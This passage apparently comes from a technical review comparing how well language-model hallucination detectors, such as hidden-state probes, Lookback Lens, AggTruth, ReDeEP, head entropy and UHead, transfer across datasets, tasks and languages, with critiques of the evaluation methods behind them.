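Simple probes may also do worse than complex ones on model-written text, even when trained on it. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, some of which the supplied passage cannot answer. On 5,000 held-out answers, a small neural network that used the average hidden state over all layers and tokens scored 0.74, while the best transformer probe, which kept layers and tokens separate, scored 0.86. But averaging over 32 layers discards a lot of information,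 and they did not try logistic regression on a single layer, so the gap may come from the averaging rather than a need for a complex classifier.

### Which layer to read

Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layer to mainly predict the next token and the early layers to extract low-level information, so they tried layers from the middle upwards. Lee and colleagues found that the best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama, between 14 and 16 for Mistral, and 18 for Qwen. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer and 0.918 for the last.

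Other studies put the best layer elsewhere. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%. CH-Wang and colleagues usually found the strongest signal between layers 10 and 20 of a 40-layer model, but on news summaries it peaked near the end. Their probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4, so some sign of error appears through most of the network.

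Choosing a probe's layer by its test results overstates the probe's performance. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate development set. Lee and colleagues propose ranking the layers by cross-validation within the training data and averaging the predictions of the five best probes. This scored 0.954, about the same as the best single layer, but it still needs labelled examples from the dataset in question. A layer chosen on one dataset may work poorly on another, as happened with SAPLMA on sentences that OPT generated.

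### The ICR score: attention and hidden states together

Some detectors use both kinds of internal number. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, compare where a layer's attention points with how the layer changes the residual stream. ICR stands for "information contribution to residual stream". For each token and layer, they compute the score as follows:

1. Subtract the token's hidden state before the layer from its hidden state after the layer. This gives the update Δx.
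2. Measure how far Δx points towards the hidden state x_j of each token in the text, using p_j = Δx · x_j / ‖x_j‖. Apply softmax to these values.
3. Average the raw attention scores over all heads in the layer, and apply softmax to those too.
4. Take the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of numbers. It is 0 if they match and at most 1.

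Suppose three tokens have attention of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The score is 0 if the update gives the same three numbers in the same order, and 0.36 if it gives them in reverse order.

Zhang and colleagues take a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block did. The score is only a rough guide, because attention heads transform the vectors they pass on. An update that came entirely from attention could still point away from the hidden states of the tokens it drew on.

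The ICR probe averages each layer's score over the answer and feeds these averages, one per layer, to a small neural network. Across three models and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. It had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 combinations. The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, with Qwen2.5-7B (0.77 vs. 0.82) and Llama-3-8B (0.73 vs. 0.77). TriviaQA supplies no passage, which might make attention less useful, but the ICR probe still outperformed SAPLMA there with Gemma-2-9B.

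Most of the signal appears to come from the hidden states. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Gemma's attention with equal weights for every token, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06. They did not test the attention part alone, so it is unclear how much the two parts overlap.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors across datasets. With Gemma, the average AUROC fell by 8.6% for ICR and 10.2% for SAPLMA. They say ICR stayed above 0.6 on the other two models, but their table for Llama-3-8B has two lower results. An ICR detector trained on SQuAD scored 0.57 on TriviaQA, and one trained on HotpotQA scored 0.59.

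ICR did much worse when Lee and colleagues ran it on their ready-made answers, averaging 0.58. They point out that its designers built it for text the model generates, so this result doesn't contradict the published scores, but it does mean that the ranking of detectors can change with the source of the answers.

### What a high score within one dataset shows

These results show that a simple classifier can often find a strong error signal in hidden states, but not that the signal is always present or the same everywhere. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained and tested their version of SAPLMA on several datasets separately, using Llama-3.3-70B. It scored 0.91 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, but 0.46 on RAGTruth, where answers should follow supplied documents. They used only 500 examples from each dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

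The source of the answers can matter just as much. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built DRIFT, a probe that uses the differences between hidden states at several layers. On HaluEval, it scored 0.96 with ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The higher score probably depended largely on traces of how the benchmark was built. An in-distribution test cannot reveal this because the held-out examples contain the same traces.

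A genuine sign of error in one dataset may not transfer to another. In the two-coordinate example, suppose wrong answers in a second dataset centre on (2, −2) instead of (2, 2), with everything else unchanged. A probe trained on the second dataset would reach 0.93, as the first did on its own data. But x + y now averages 0 for both right and wrong answers, so it scores 0.5. The more accurate x + 9y does even worse, at 0.12, because it relies mainly on the coordinate that changed sign. Lee and colleagues' three datasets resemble this example because their mean shifts are close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12.

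## Which detector transfers better when answers must follow a supplied text?

Chuang and colleagues first claimed that attention features transfer better than hidden-state probes, after training both kinds of detector on one task and testing them on another. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, the middle one containing the answer. GPT-4o marked any unsupported phrases in the output. People who checked samples of its verdicts agreed with 97% of them for summaries and 94% for answers.

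Both kinds of detector used logistic regression. Lookback Lens took one lookback ratio per attention head as input, and each probe took the hidden state at layer 24, 28 or 32. The table compares Lookback Lens with the layer-28 probe by AUROC.

| Text scored | Trained on | Lookback, same task | Probe, same task | Lookback, other task | Probe, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
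| Marked spans | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

On marked spans, each detector transfers slightly better than the other in one direction between summaries and questions. The probe trained on summaries did slightly better on questions than on held-out summaries, which suggests that the question set was easier for it. Marking the spans also makes the test artificial. The supported spans are whole error-free answers, or everything before the first error or after the last one, so they probably tend to be longer than the unsupported ones.

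The windows are closer to real use, and on them Lookback Lens leads by 0.07 to 0.08 in both directions of transfer. Chuang and colleagues tried several other hidden-state inputs, including four layers joined together, an average over all layers, and the outputs of the attention blocks, but none scored above 0.607 on the other task. Lookback Lens's score of 0.66 is still weak, because it means about a third of the pairs are in the wrong order.

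### Could the same text be in both halves of the data?

The probe's same-task scores on windows look too good. Chuang and colleagues used every eight-token window, so neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens and usually have the same label. They measured same-task performance by two-fold validation, training on half the data, testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. They do not say whether they kept all the windows from one answer in the same half, so the probe may have been tested on windows nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

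Shuffling the windows individually would leave most test windows with a near-copy in the training half. A window in the middle of an answer would have a 75% chance of sharing seven tokens with at least one training window, and a 94% chance of sharing at least six. A probe could then score well by memorising the labels of particular pieces of text, without learning anything general about errors.

The scores fit this explanation. Windows should be harder than marked spans, and Lookback Lens scored lower on them. The probe's scores were higher on windows, rising from 0.914 to 0.973 on questions and from 0.833 to 0.952 on summaries. Windows also provide many more training examples, which may account for some of the rise.

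If this kind of leakage occurred, it inflated the probe's 0.97 on the original task, so the fall to 0.58 overstates how much performance the probe lost by changing task. Leakage would not inflate scores on the new task, because none of that task's text was in the training data, so Lookback Lens's lead there doesn't depend on how the folds were made.

### Using the detectors to choose what the model writes

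Chuang and colleagues also used the detectors to guide the model as it wrote. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the model keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk of error. It repeats this until the text is finished. All the detectors in this test were trained on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

On XSum, another set of news articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged fully supported rose from 49.0% without guidance to 58.6% with Lookback Lens. It was between 47.5% and 48.9% with the three probes. The probe runs used the same sampling procedure, so sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, which could favour a detector that had learned GPT-4o's biases, but the probes learned from the same labels and did not raise the share. Lookback Lens came close to the 59.0%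 reached by an entailment model (one trained to judge whether one text follows from another), which was trained on about 731,000 examples.

This is strong evidence about transfer to a new dataset, but not about transfer to a new task. On Natural Questions, where the task does change, Lookback Lens raised the share of correct answers from 71.2% to 74.2%, and two of the probes raised it to 73.9%. The 0.3-point difference between them is far too small to favour either kind of detector. In a third test, on 50 conversations, GPT-4o rated how faithful the model's second reply was to the chat so far. The average was 6.08 out of 10 without guidance, 6.27 with Lookback Lens, and between 5.49 and 5.71 with the probes.

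The size of the XSum gain depends on the settings. With four-token continuations, Lookback Lens reached only 53.2%, compared with 51.2% for the best probe at any length. Each figure comes from a single run. When guiding the model, the detector compares eight candidates that continue the same text, so it doesn't have to handle differences in topic or prompt, as it would when ranking answers across a dataset.

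### Four models and a different prompt

Matys and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025, again using eight-token windows and GPT-4o labels. They trained question-answering detectors on Natural Questions and summarization detectors on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then tested each detector on a second dataset for the same task (HotpotQA for question answering, XSum for summarization) and on both datasets for the other task.

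In this comparison, Lookback Lens ran only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, because its code was hard to adapt to other models. Which detector transferred better depended on the direction of transfer. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, Lookback Lens scored 0.643 on XSum and 0.681 on CNN/Daily Mail, ahead of the layer-24 probe at 0.625 and 0.629. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, it scored 0.523 on HotpotQA and 0.521 on Natural Questions, close to guessing, while the probe scored 0.707 and 0.628. The classifiers released by Chuang and colleagues scored 0.506 on both question sets, though their paper reported 0.660 for the same kind of transfer.

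Matys and colleagues suggest that counting the whole prompt as context makes the lookback ratio fragile. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the passage, 0.3 on the rest of the prompt and 0.2 on the answer so far. If it moves 0.3 from the passage to the question, the ratio stays the same, even though the head now attends much less to the passage. A summary prompt contains no question, so a classifier trained on summaries has no examples of this shift.

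This explanation is plausible but unproven. Matys and colleagues do not report the obvious check, recomputing the ratio with only the passage as context. Their features also differ from the ratio in other ways, such as which step's attention map describes a token. Later researchers have not settled on one definition of the ratio. *LEMON* (2026) still describes it as a comparison between the prompt and the response.

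The two experiments used the same model and datasets, but their error rates also differed. In the original data, the model made fewer errors on questions than on summaries. Matys and colleagues found the opposite, with 74% of the summaries and 55% of the answers to Natural Questions free of hallucinations. Different prompts, examples or labelling instructions could have caused this. Lookback Lens succeeded in one direction of transfer in the original experiment, but not after a fairly modest change of set-up.

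### AggTruth against the probes

The table compares the probes with AggTruth, the name Matys and colleagues give their passage-only summaries of attention. It shows the AUROC on the other task, averaged over the two target datasets. The probes read layer 24, or layer 34 for Gemma-2, which has more layers. AggTruth uses the sum of the passage weights for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and the Jensen–Shannon distance between heads for the other two models.

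| Model | Trained on | Probe | AggTruth, all heads | AggTruth, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Summaries | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
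| Gemma-2-9B | Summaries | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

With selected heads, AggTruth beats the probe in 13 of the 16 tests, and its average lead over all 16 is about 0.05. But this comparison favours AggTruth, because Matys and colleagues chose the measure and the method of selecting heads by how close the results came to the best score on each test set. Someone with labels for only one task could not make that choice. If AggTruth uses all heads, it wins 10 of the 16 tests and its average lead falls to about 0.03. Even this comparison may slightly favour AggTruth, because the choice of measure still depended on the test results.

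For Llama-2, head selection helped most when the detector moved from questions to XSum, raising the score from 0.582 to 0.670. Chuang and colleagues had found that using fewer heads made transfer worse, but they tried no more than 100 of the 1,024. Matys and colleagues usually got their best results with about half the heads or more.

The probes were less consistent than AggTruth. When Matys and colleagues trained a probe on summaries using Gemma's last layer, it scored 0.316 on HotpotQA, much worse than guessing. The lowest cross-task score for AggTruth with selected heads was 0.609. But the Llama-3.1 probe trained on summaries scored 0.860 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.766 for AggTruth.

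Much of the probes' apparent loss on new tasks also appeared on new data for the same task. With Llama-2, the layer-24 probe trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries scored 0.982 in cross-validation, 0.700 on XSum and 0.707 on HotpotQA. AggTruth started lower, at 0.885, but scored almost the same as the probe on XSum (0.706) and slightly higher on HotpotQA (0.724). The probe's lead in cross-validation therefore disappeared on XSum, which is another set of news articles. With Gemma, however, the last-layer probe trained on Natural Questions scored higher than AggTruth on HotpotQA (0.824 compared with 0.742).

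### A test that favours the probe

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The team used Gemma-2-9B to read text that another model had written. Their probe used the hidden state at the final full stop, while their version of Lookback Lens averaged the lookback ratios over the last sentence and counted only the source as context.

O'Neill and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The probe scored 0.97 on XSum and 0.99 on CNN and Daily Mail, 5 to 8 points ahead of Lookback Lens. On ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one (for example, a bald character goes for a haircut), the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48. When they trained the probe on one news dataset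 and tested it on the other, it lost very little accuracy. Lookback Lens also transferred, but less well.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the errors were deliberate. GPT-4.1 wrote the news continuations, with instructions either to stick to the article or to add a false detail. The two datasets may therefore share traces of those instructions, and a probe that detects the traces would transfer between them without detecting natural errors. Chuang and colleagues decided against an existing benchmark partly because of a similar problem. GPT-3.5 had written its hallucinated examples and people had written the others, so a classifier might simply learn to tell the two sources apart. O'Neill and colleagues avoid that problem by having the same model write both versions. A second weakness is that both datasets consist of news, which makes this a mild test of transfer.

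### When a detector recognises the task instead of the error

A more basic objection, from work on RAGTruth, is that some high scores have little to do with errors. RAGTruth is a dataset of answers from six models in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data.

One of the leading detectors on RAGTruth was ReDeEP. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, designed it to combine two scores:

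- The *external context score* measures how well the model uses the supplied text. For each head, it takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention, averages their last-layer hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the current token.
- The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. It converts the residual stream into word probabilities before and after the block, and measures the difference between the two.

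ReDeEP sums the second score over certain late layers and subtracts the sum of the first score over certain heads, with a weight on each sum. A high result indicates a likely hallucination. ReDeEP combines the two kinds of detector, because it uses attention only to choose which tokens to compare and uses hidden states to compare them.

Sun and colleagues also found that hallucinations occurred mainly because the model lost information that its heads had attended to, rather than because the heads failed to attend to the source. If this is right, a detector that uses only attention weights would miss many errors, because the weights look normal when the model attends to the right passage but then fails to use it.

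With Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.733 on RAGTruth when it scored individual tokens and 0.746 when it scored longer chunks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed that a far simpler rule does almost as well, scoring 0.712 without using the answer's text. The rule flags every description written from structured data and no other answers.

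The rule works because Llama-2-7B hallucinates much more often when writing descriptions than on the other two tasks. Judging from the figures Dubanowska and colleagues report, the test set has 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. Flagging every description therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound ones (12.1%). Since ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712.

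A detector could easily pick up on this difference, because the structured-data prompts contain JSON, a format full of braces and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2's hidden states to recognise these prompts, and it made no mistakes.

ReDeEP's token version scored far lower within each task than on the three tasks combined: 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on descriptions, which is worse than guessing. Recognising which task an answer came from cannot explain every combined score, though. Ranking answers solely by their task's error rate would score only 0.713 on this test set, whereas a logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.795. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached 0.841 by first converting the hidden states into a longer list of features,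 most of them zero. These detectors must find some differences within tasks, although the combined score still overstates how well they do so.

Lookback Lens and AggTruth avoid this problem because they train each detector on one task and run each test on one dataset. Other differences between the right and wrong answers in a dataset could still distort their results.

### Near-chance results on new data

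Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.514, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) 0.503, SAPLMA 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. They conclude that no method they tested generalises to new data.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence of failed transfer than they look. ReDeEP's score on SQuAD was the same, 0.516, when its settings came from SQuAD itself, so transfer did not lower it. Logistic regression reached 0.686 when trained on SQuAD, so its score did have room to fall. The two datasets were also labelled differently. RAGTruth's annotators looked for statements that the source did not support, while on SQuAD a language model compared each answer with a reference.

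The AUROCs for the logistic regressions and random forests are also suspect, because they are usually almost identical to the average recall (the share of answers in a class that the detector classifies correctly, averaged over the two classes). This happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of risk scores. If so, a detector that still ranks answers well would appear to be guessing if its threshold no longer suited the new data. SAPLMA's figures don't follow this pattern, yet its score of 0.552 is still poor, so the calculation probably doesn't fully explain the probes' poor results.

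ReDeEP's clearest loss was on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied text. With Llama-3-8B it scored 0.622 when Dubanowska and colleagues tuned its settings on Dolly and 0.501 when they tuned them on RAGTruth. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that ReDeEP could not process 14% to 22% of the responses in TRIVIA+, a benchmark with longer documents, because the contexts were too long. Matys and colleagues limited their tests to 4,096 tokens, partly because some models restrict attention to a sliding window, which makes it impossible to extract attention weights over a longer passage.

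Dubanowska and colleagues tested only one detector that uses attention weights directly, ReDeEP, and it uses them only to pick tokens. They did not test Lookback Lens, AggTruth or head entropy. Their results are a serious warning about hidden-state probes and about scores that combine several tasks, but they do not contradict the modest lead that Matys and colleagues found for attention features.

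## Which detector transfers better when answers are judged right or wrong?

The experiments on head entropy give the most direct evidence on transfer when the target is answer correctness instead of contextual hallucination. The two versions of that work differ in their claims, and some of the figures in the later one conflict with each other.

### Head entropy against the lookback ratio

Ostmeier and colleagues released the first version in February 2026. They ran two Llama and three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each. They prompted the models for very short answers (one to three words on TriviaQA), followed by a certainty from 0 to 100. They judged correctness mainly by exact match with the reference answer. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on up to 50,000 examples and tested it on a separate validation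 set.

To measure transfer, they trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. The table shows the AUROC averaged over models and datasets.

| Detector | Own dataset | Other two datasets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head entropy | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Both detectors lost a lot of accuracy. Head entropy kept about two-thirds of its margin over chance, while the lookback ratio kept just over half. In the abstract, Ostmeier and colleagues report head entropy's advantage on new datasets as 8.5%, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference in AUROC is 0.06, ranging from 0.01 on one model to 0.12 on another.

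This comparison suggests that the spread of a head's attention is a more stable sign of a wrong answer than where that attention falls. But the lookback ratio was at a disadvantage, because Chuang and colleagues designed it to detect text that strays from a source, and TriviaQA has no source. The answers are also so short that the average weight on generated tokens covers only a handful of tokens, which probably makes the ratio noisy. Both features come from attention weights, so the comparison can't show whether attention transfers better than hidden states.

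The February transfer table doesn't include a hidden-state probe, although other tests in the paper do. On familiar data, head entropy beat the logistic-regression baselines by an average of 0.02. Its scores varied by dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, 0.87 on HotpotQA, and 0.74 on MedMCQA. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.92, 0.85, and 0.95 on the same datasets.

The hidden-state probe did especially badly on MedMCQA. With Llama-3.2-3B it scored 0.56, compared with 0.72 for head entropy. Even the average probability the model gave its own tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.68.

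Ostmeier and colleagues suspected that MedMCQA's test questions differ from its training questions, so they repeated the evaluation on questions held out from the training set. Head entropy's score rose to 0.79 and the probe's to 0.61, and they concluded that the official test set is a kind of new distribution. But the token-probability score, which was not trained on MedMCQA, also rose, to 0.74. A simpler explanation is that errors on the official test questions are harder for any method to detect, so head entropy's drop from 0.79 to 0.72 on those questions is weak evidence about transfer. The figures may also be unreliable. The table for Llama-3.1-8B repeats 15 of the 16 numbers in the table for the smaller model, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

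### Predicting an error from the question alone

Ostmeier and colleagues also compared head entropy with hidden states using classifiers trained on the question section alone, which includes any passages or options. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Head entropy | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.68 |

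The paper's headline averages, 0.74 for head entropy and 0.63 for hidden states, come from a second table that lists results by model. Averaging the rows above gives 0.73 and 0.62. The averages should agree if both tables cover the same tests, and rounding doesn't fully explain the gap for head entropy. The differences are too small to affect the comparison.

HotpotQA may be the weakest case because its question section is mostly passages, many of them irrelevant to the question. Averaging a head's entropy over all that text could hide the signal from the few tokens that matter.

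van Dijk found a similar pattern with the divergence of attention from an even spread. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77 and the answer alone gave 0.87. Pooling all the tokens gave 0.82, so adding the prompt made the answer's signal weaker.

A score based only on the question cannot detect a mistake, because the model hasn't answered yet. It must reflect something about the question, such as how obscure its subject is, and that signal may be specific to one dataset. A drug name might mark the harder questions in a medical exam but not in a trivia quiz. The question-only classifiers appear to have been tested only on questions from the dataset they were trained on, so their lead of 0.11 over hidden states is not evidence about transfer.

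The model computes its attention weights from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain the information that head entropy measures. But entropy is a non-linear function of many tokens' hidden states, and head entropy draws on every layer, so logistic regression on one hidden state can't reconstruct it. The probe's lower score shows how much a simple probe extracts, which may be much less than the hidden states contain.

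### How much did the hidden-state probe lose?

The later version, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, adds a Gemma model and expands the original three datasets to five, with mathematical reasoning and claim verification as the additions. The main claim also changed. In February, Ostmeier and colleagues presented head entropy as an input to a trained classifier and reported that measures without training did much worse. The new abstract leads with the training-free average over all heads.

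This version does compare head entropy with a hidden-state probe under transfer. The two were level on familiar data, at 0.867 for head entropy and 0.868 for hidden states. That makes the comparison fairer than many others in this field, since neither detector starts with an advantage. Unfortunately, the paper gives incompatible accounts of what happened next:

- In the abstract, Ostmeier and colleagues give the training-free average an AUROC of 0.736 and say that it matches a hidden-state probe on new datasets. The text has 0.739 for this comparison. On this account, the transferred probe scores about 0.74.
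- In the appendix, the transferred hidden-state probe scores 0.62 and head entropy scores 0.74.
- The text also reports that transfer cost the hidden-state probe 0.299 and head entropy 0.131.

Subtracting those losses from the scores on familiar data gives a third pair of figures.

| Part of the paper | Hidden states, new dataset | Head entropy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract and matching claim in the text | about 0.74 | about 0.74 (no training) |
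| Appendix | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Scores on familiar data minus reported losses | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Head entropy's score is about the same in every row, so the disagreement is only about the hidden-state probe's score. If the probe scored 0.74, its score fell about as much as head entropy's did, and attention had no advantage under transfer. If it scored 0.57 to 0.62, head entropy led by 0.12 to 0.17, which would be among the clearest results in favour of attention features.

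The larger loss is better supported, because two separate parts of the paper give the probe scores far below 0.74. Those scores differ by 0.05, possibly because they are averages over different sets of tests. A mix-up with the transferred head-entropy classifier could explain the abstract, since that classifier also scores 0.74 and the training-free average does match it.

Ostmeier and colleagues may instead have improved the hidden-state probe late in the work, perhaps by choosing a better layer, and left older results elsewhere in the paper, in which case the abstract would be right. Researchers also have little reason to understate their own method's lead in an abstract. Their code is public, so rerunning the transfer tests should settle the question. Until then, a large advantage for head entropy is more likely, but that conclusion is too uncertain to rely on heavily by itself.

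### Do labels from another dataset help?

When moved to a new dataset, the head-entropy classifier's score fell by 0.131 on average, from 0.867 to 0.736. The training-free average, a fixed formula that uses no labels, also scored 0.736, so the trained classifier did no better than the formula on new datasets.

The weights a trained classifier gives the attention heads help a lot on familiar data, but they seem to be largely specific to the dataset. Ostmeier and colleagues had already suggested this in February, when they noted that every logistic-regression method they tested generalised imperfectly.

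This makes the training-free average attractive for a task with no labelled answers. According to the later abstract, it adds less than 1% overhead to running the model. But it did far worse on Llama-3.1-8B than on the Qwen3 models, so anyone relying on it would still need some labelled answers to check that it works on their model.

### From biographies to other topics

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) make a second comparison under transfer in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, using long answers instead of short ones. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write 3,300 biographies without any source text. GPT-4o split these into about 58,000 claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. They trained several detectors on the biographies and tested them on 100 texts about each of seven other subjects, such as cities and films.

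For each token, their detector, UHead, takes in every head's attention weights on the preceding few tokens (two in the best version) and the model's highest next-token probabilities. A small transformer processes these inputs for the whole text, with the tokens of one claim marked, and gives that claim a risk score.

They compared UHead with Lookback Lens, Factoscope and the neural-network form of SAPLMA. Factoscope uses hidden states and measures of how the model's top word choices change from layer to layer.

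The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), not AUROCs. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are false, so the baseline changes from subject to subject.

| Test subject | Guessing | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | UHead |
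|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

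The score from guessing changes, which makes it hard to tell how much each detector lost. SAPLMA's score fell from 0.54 on biographies to 0.27 on films, but rose from about 1.9 times the guessing score to 2.7 times. The figures are more useful for comparing detectors within a row.

Lookback Lens was slightly ahead of SAPLMA on biographies, but it beat SAPLMA on only three of the seven new subjects (cities, inventions and events). Its average over the seven was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for SAPLMA. If lookback ratios transferred better than hidden states, its lead should have grown on the new subjects instead of disappearing. However, the two detectors also use different classifiers, and Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the weakness of Lookback Lens to its linear classifier.

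UHead beat SAPLMA on six of the seven, often by a wide margin, and trailed by 0.01 on the other, landmarks. Each test set has over 2,000 claims, but they come from only 100 texts, and claims from the same text are not independent. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is therefore too small to interpret.

The change of subject is also fairly mild. Every prompt asks the same model to write about something famous, and GPT-4o labels the claims in the same way. Moving from trivia to a medical exam, as in the head-entropy experiments, changes much more.

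Neither Lookback Lens nor SAPLMA clearly wins across subjects, but Lookback Lens does better across languages. Shelmanov and colleagues trained the detectors on English biographies, using Gemma-2-9B, and tested them on biographies in other languages. Lookback Lens beat SAPLMA by 0.58 to 0.51 in Russian and by 0.48 to 0.33 in Chinese, and they tied at 0.39 in German. In Chinese, SAPLMA did worse than the model's average token entropy, which needs no training and scored 0.44. UHead matched Lookback Lens in Russian and beat both detectors in the other two languages. The language test also used a different model from the subject test, so language may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

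### Is it the attention or the classifier?

Unlike SAPLMA, UHead also uses token probabilities and has a transformer that can combine information from across the text. UHead's success therefore doesn't show that attention weights transfer better than hidden states.

Factoscope is a better comparison because Shelmanov and colleagues ran its features through the same kind of transformer as UHead's. UHead beat it on all seven new subjects, averaging 0.44 against 0.37. But UHead was already ahead on biographies, so part of its lead did not come from better transfer. UHead's transformer was also three times as wide and had two layers instead of one.

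They also tested several sets of inputs with the UHead design. These scores come from biographies kept aside for validation.

| Inputs | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.582 |
| Factoscope features | 0.588 |
| Attention weights, token probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |

The largest gap, 0.642 against 0.582, reflects both attention and token probabilities. There is no row for attention weights or probabilities alone, so their separate contributions are unknown. Lookback ratios isolate attention better. They score 0.027 above hidden states with the same type of classifier, which supports the view that the linear classifier limited Lookback Lens's performance. All of these tests stay within biographies, so they don't show whether the order would hold on films or landmarks.

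Adding hidden states to the best set of inputs lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.589. Extra information shouldn't hurt an ideal classifier, so the likely problem is training. Shelmanov and colleagues found that networks using hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those using attention sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. They argue that hidden states hold a lot of information about the subject matter, which gives a network more chance patterns to learn. This is plausible, but hidden states also supply many more numbers per token than most of the attention features, and a larger input can cause overfitting whatever it contains. Stronger regularisation might close some of the gap, but they already searched over dropout and weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting, so an easy fix seems unlikely.

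More varied training data made little difference to UHead. Adding texts from every subject except the one being tested raised its score by at most 0.02 and left it unchanged on four of the seven subjects. The added texts were a fairly small share of the total, 700 alongside 3,300 biographies. These results give only weak support for Shelmanov and colleagues' optimism that more data would help.

### High scores without a transfer test

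Other studies report that attention predicts correctness well, but they do not test the detector on a new dataset. Van Dijk (2026) used three models and four datasets. AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Every score comes from cross-validation within one dataset, and van Dijk leaves testing across datasets to future work.

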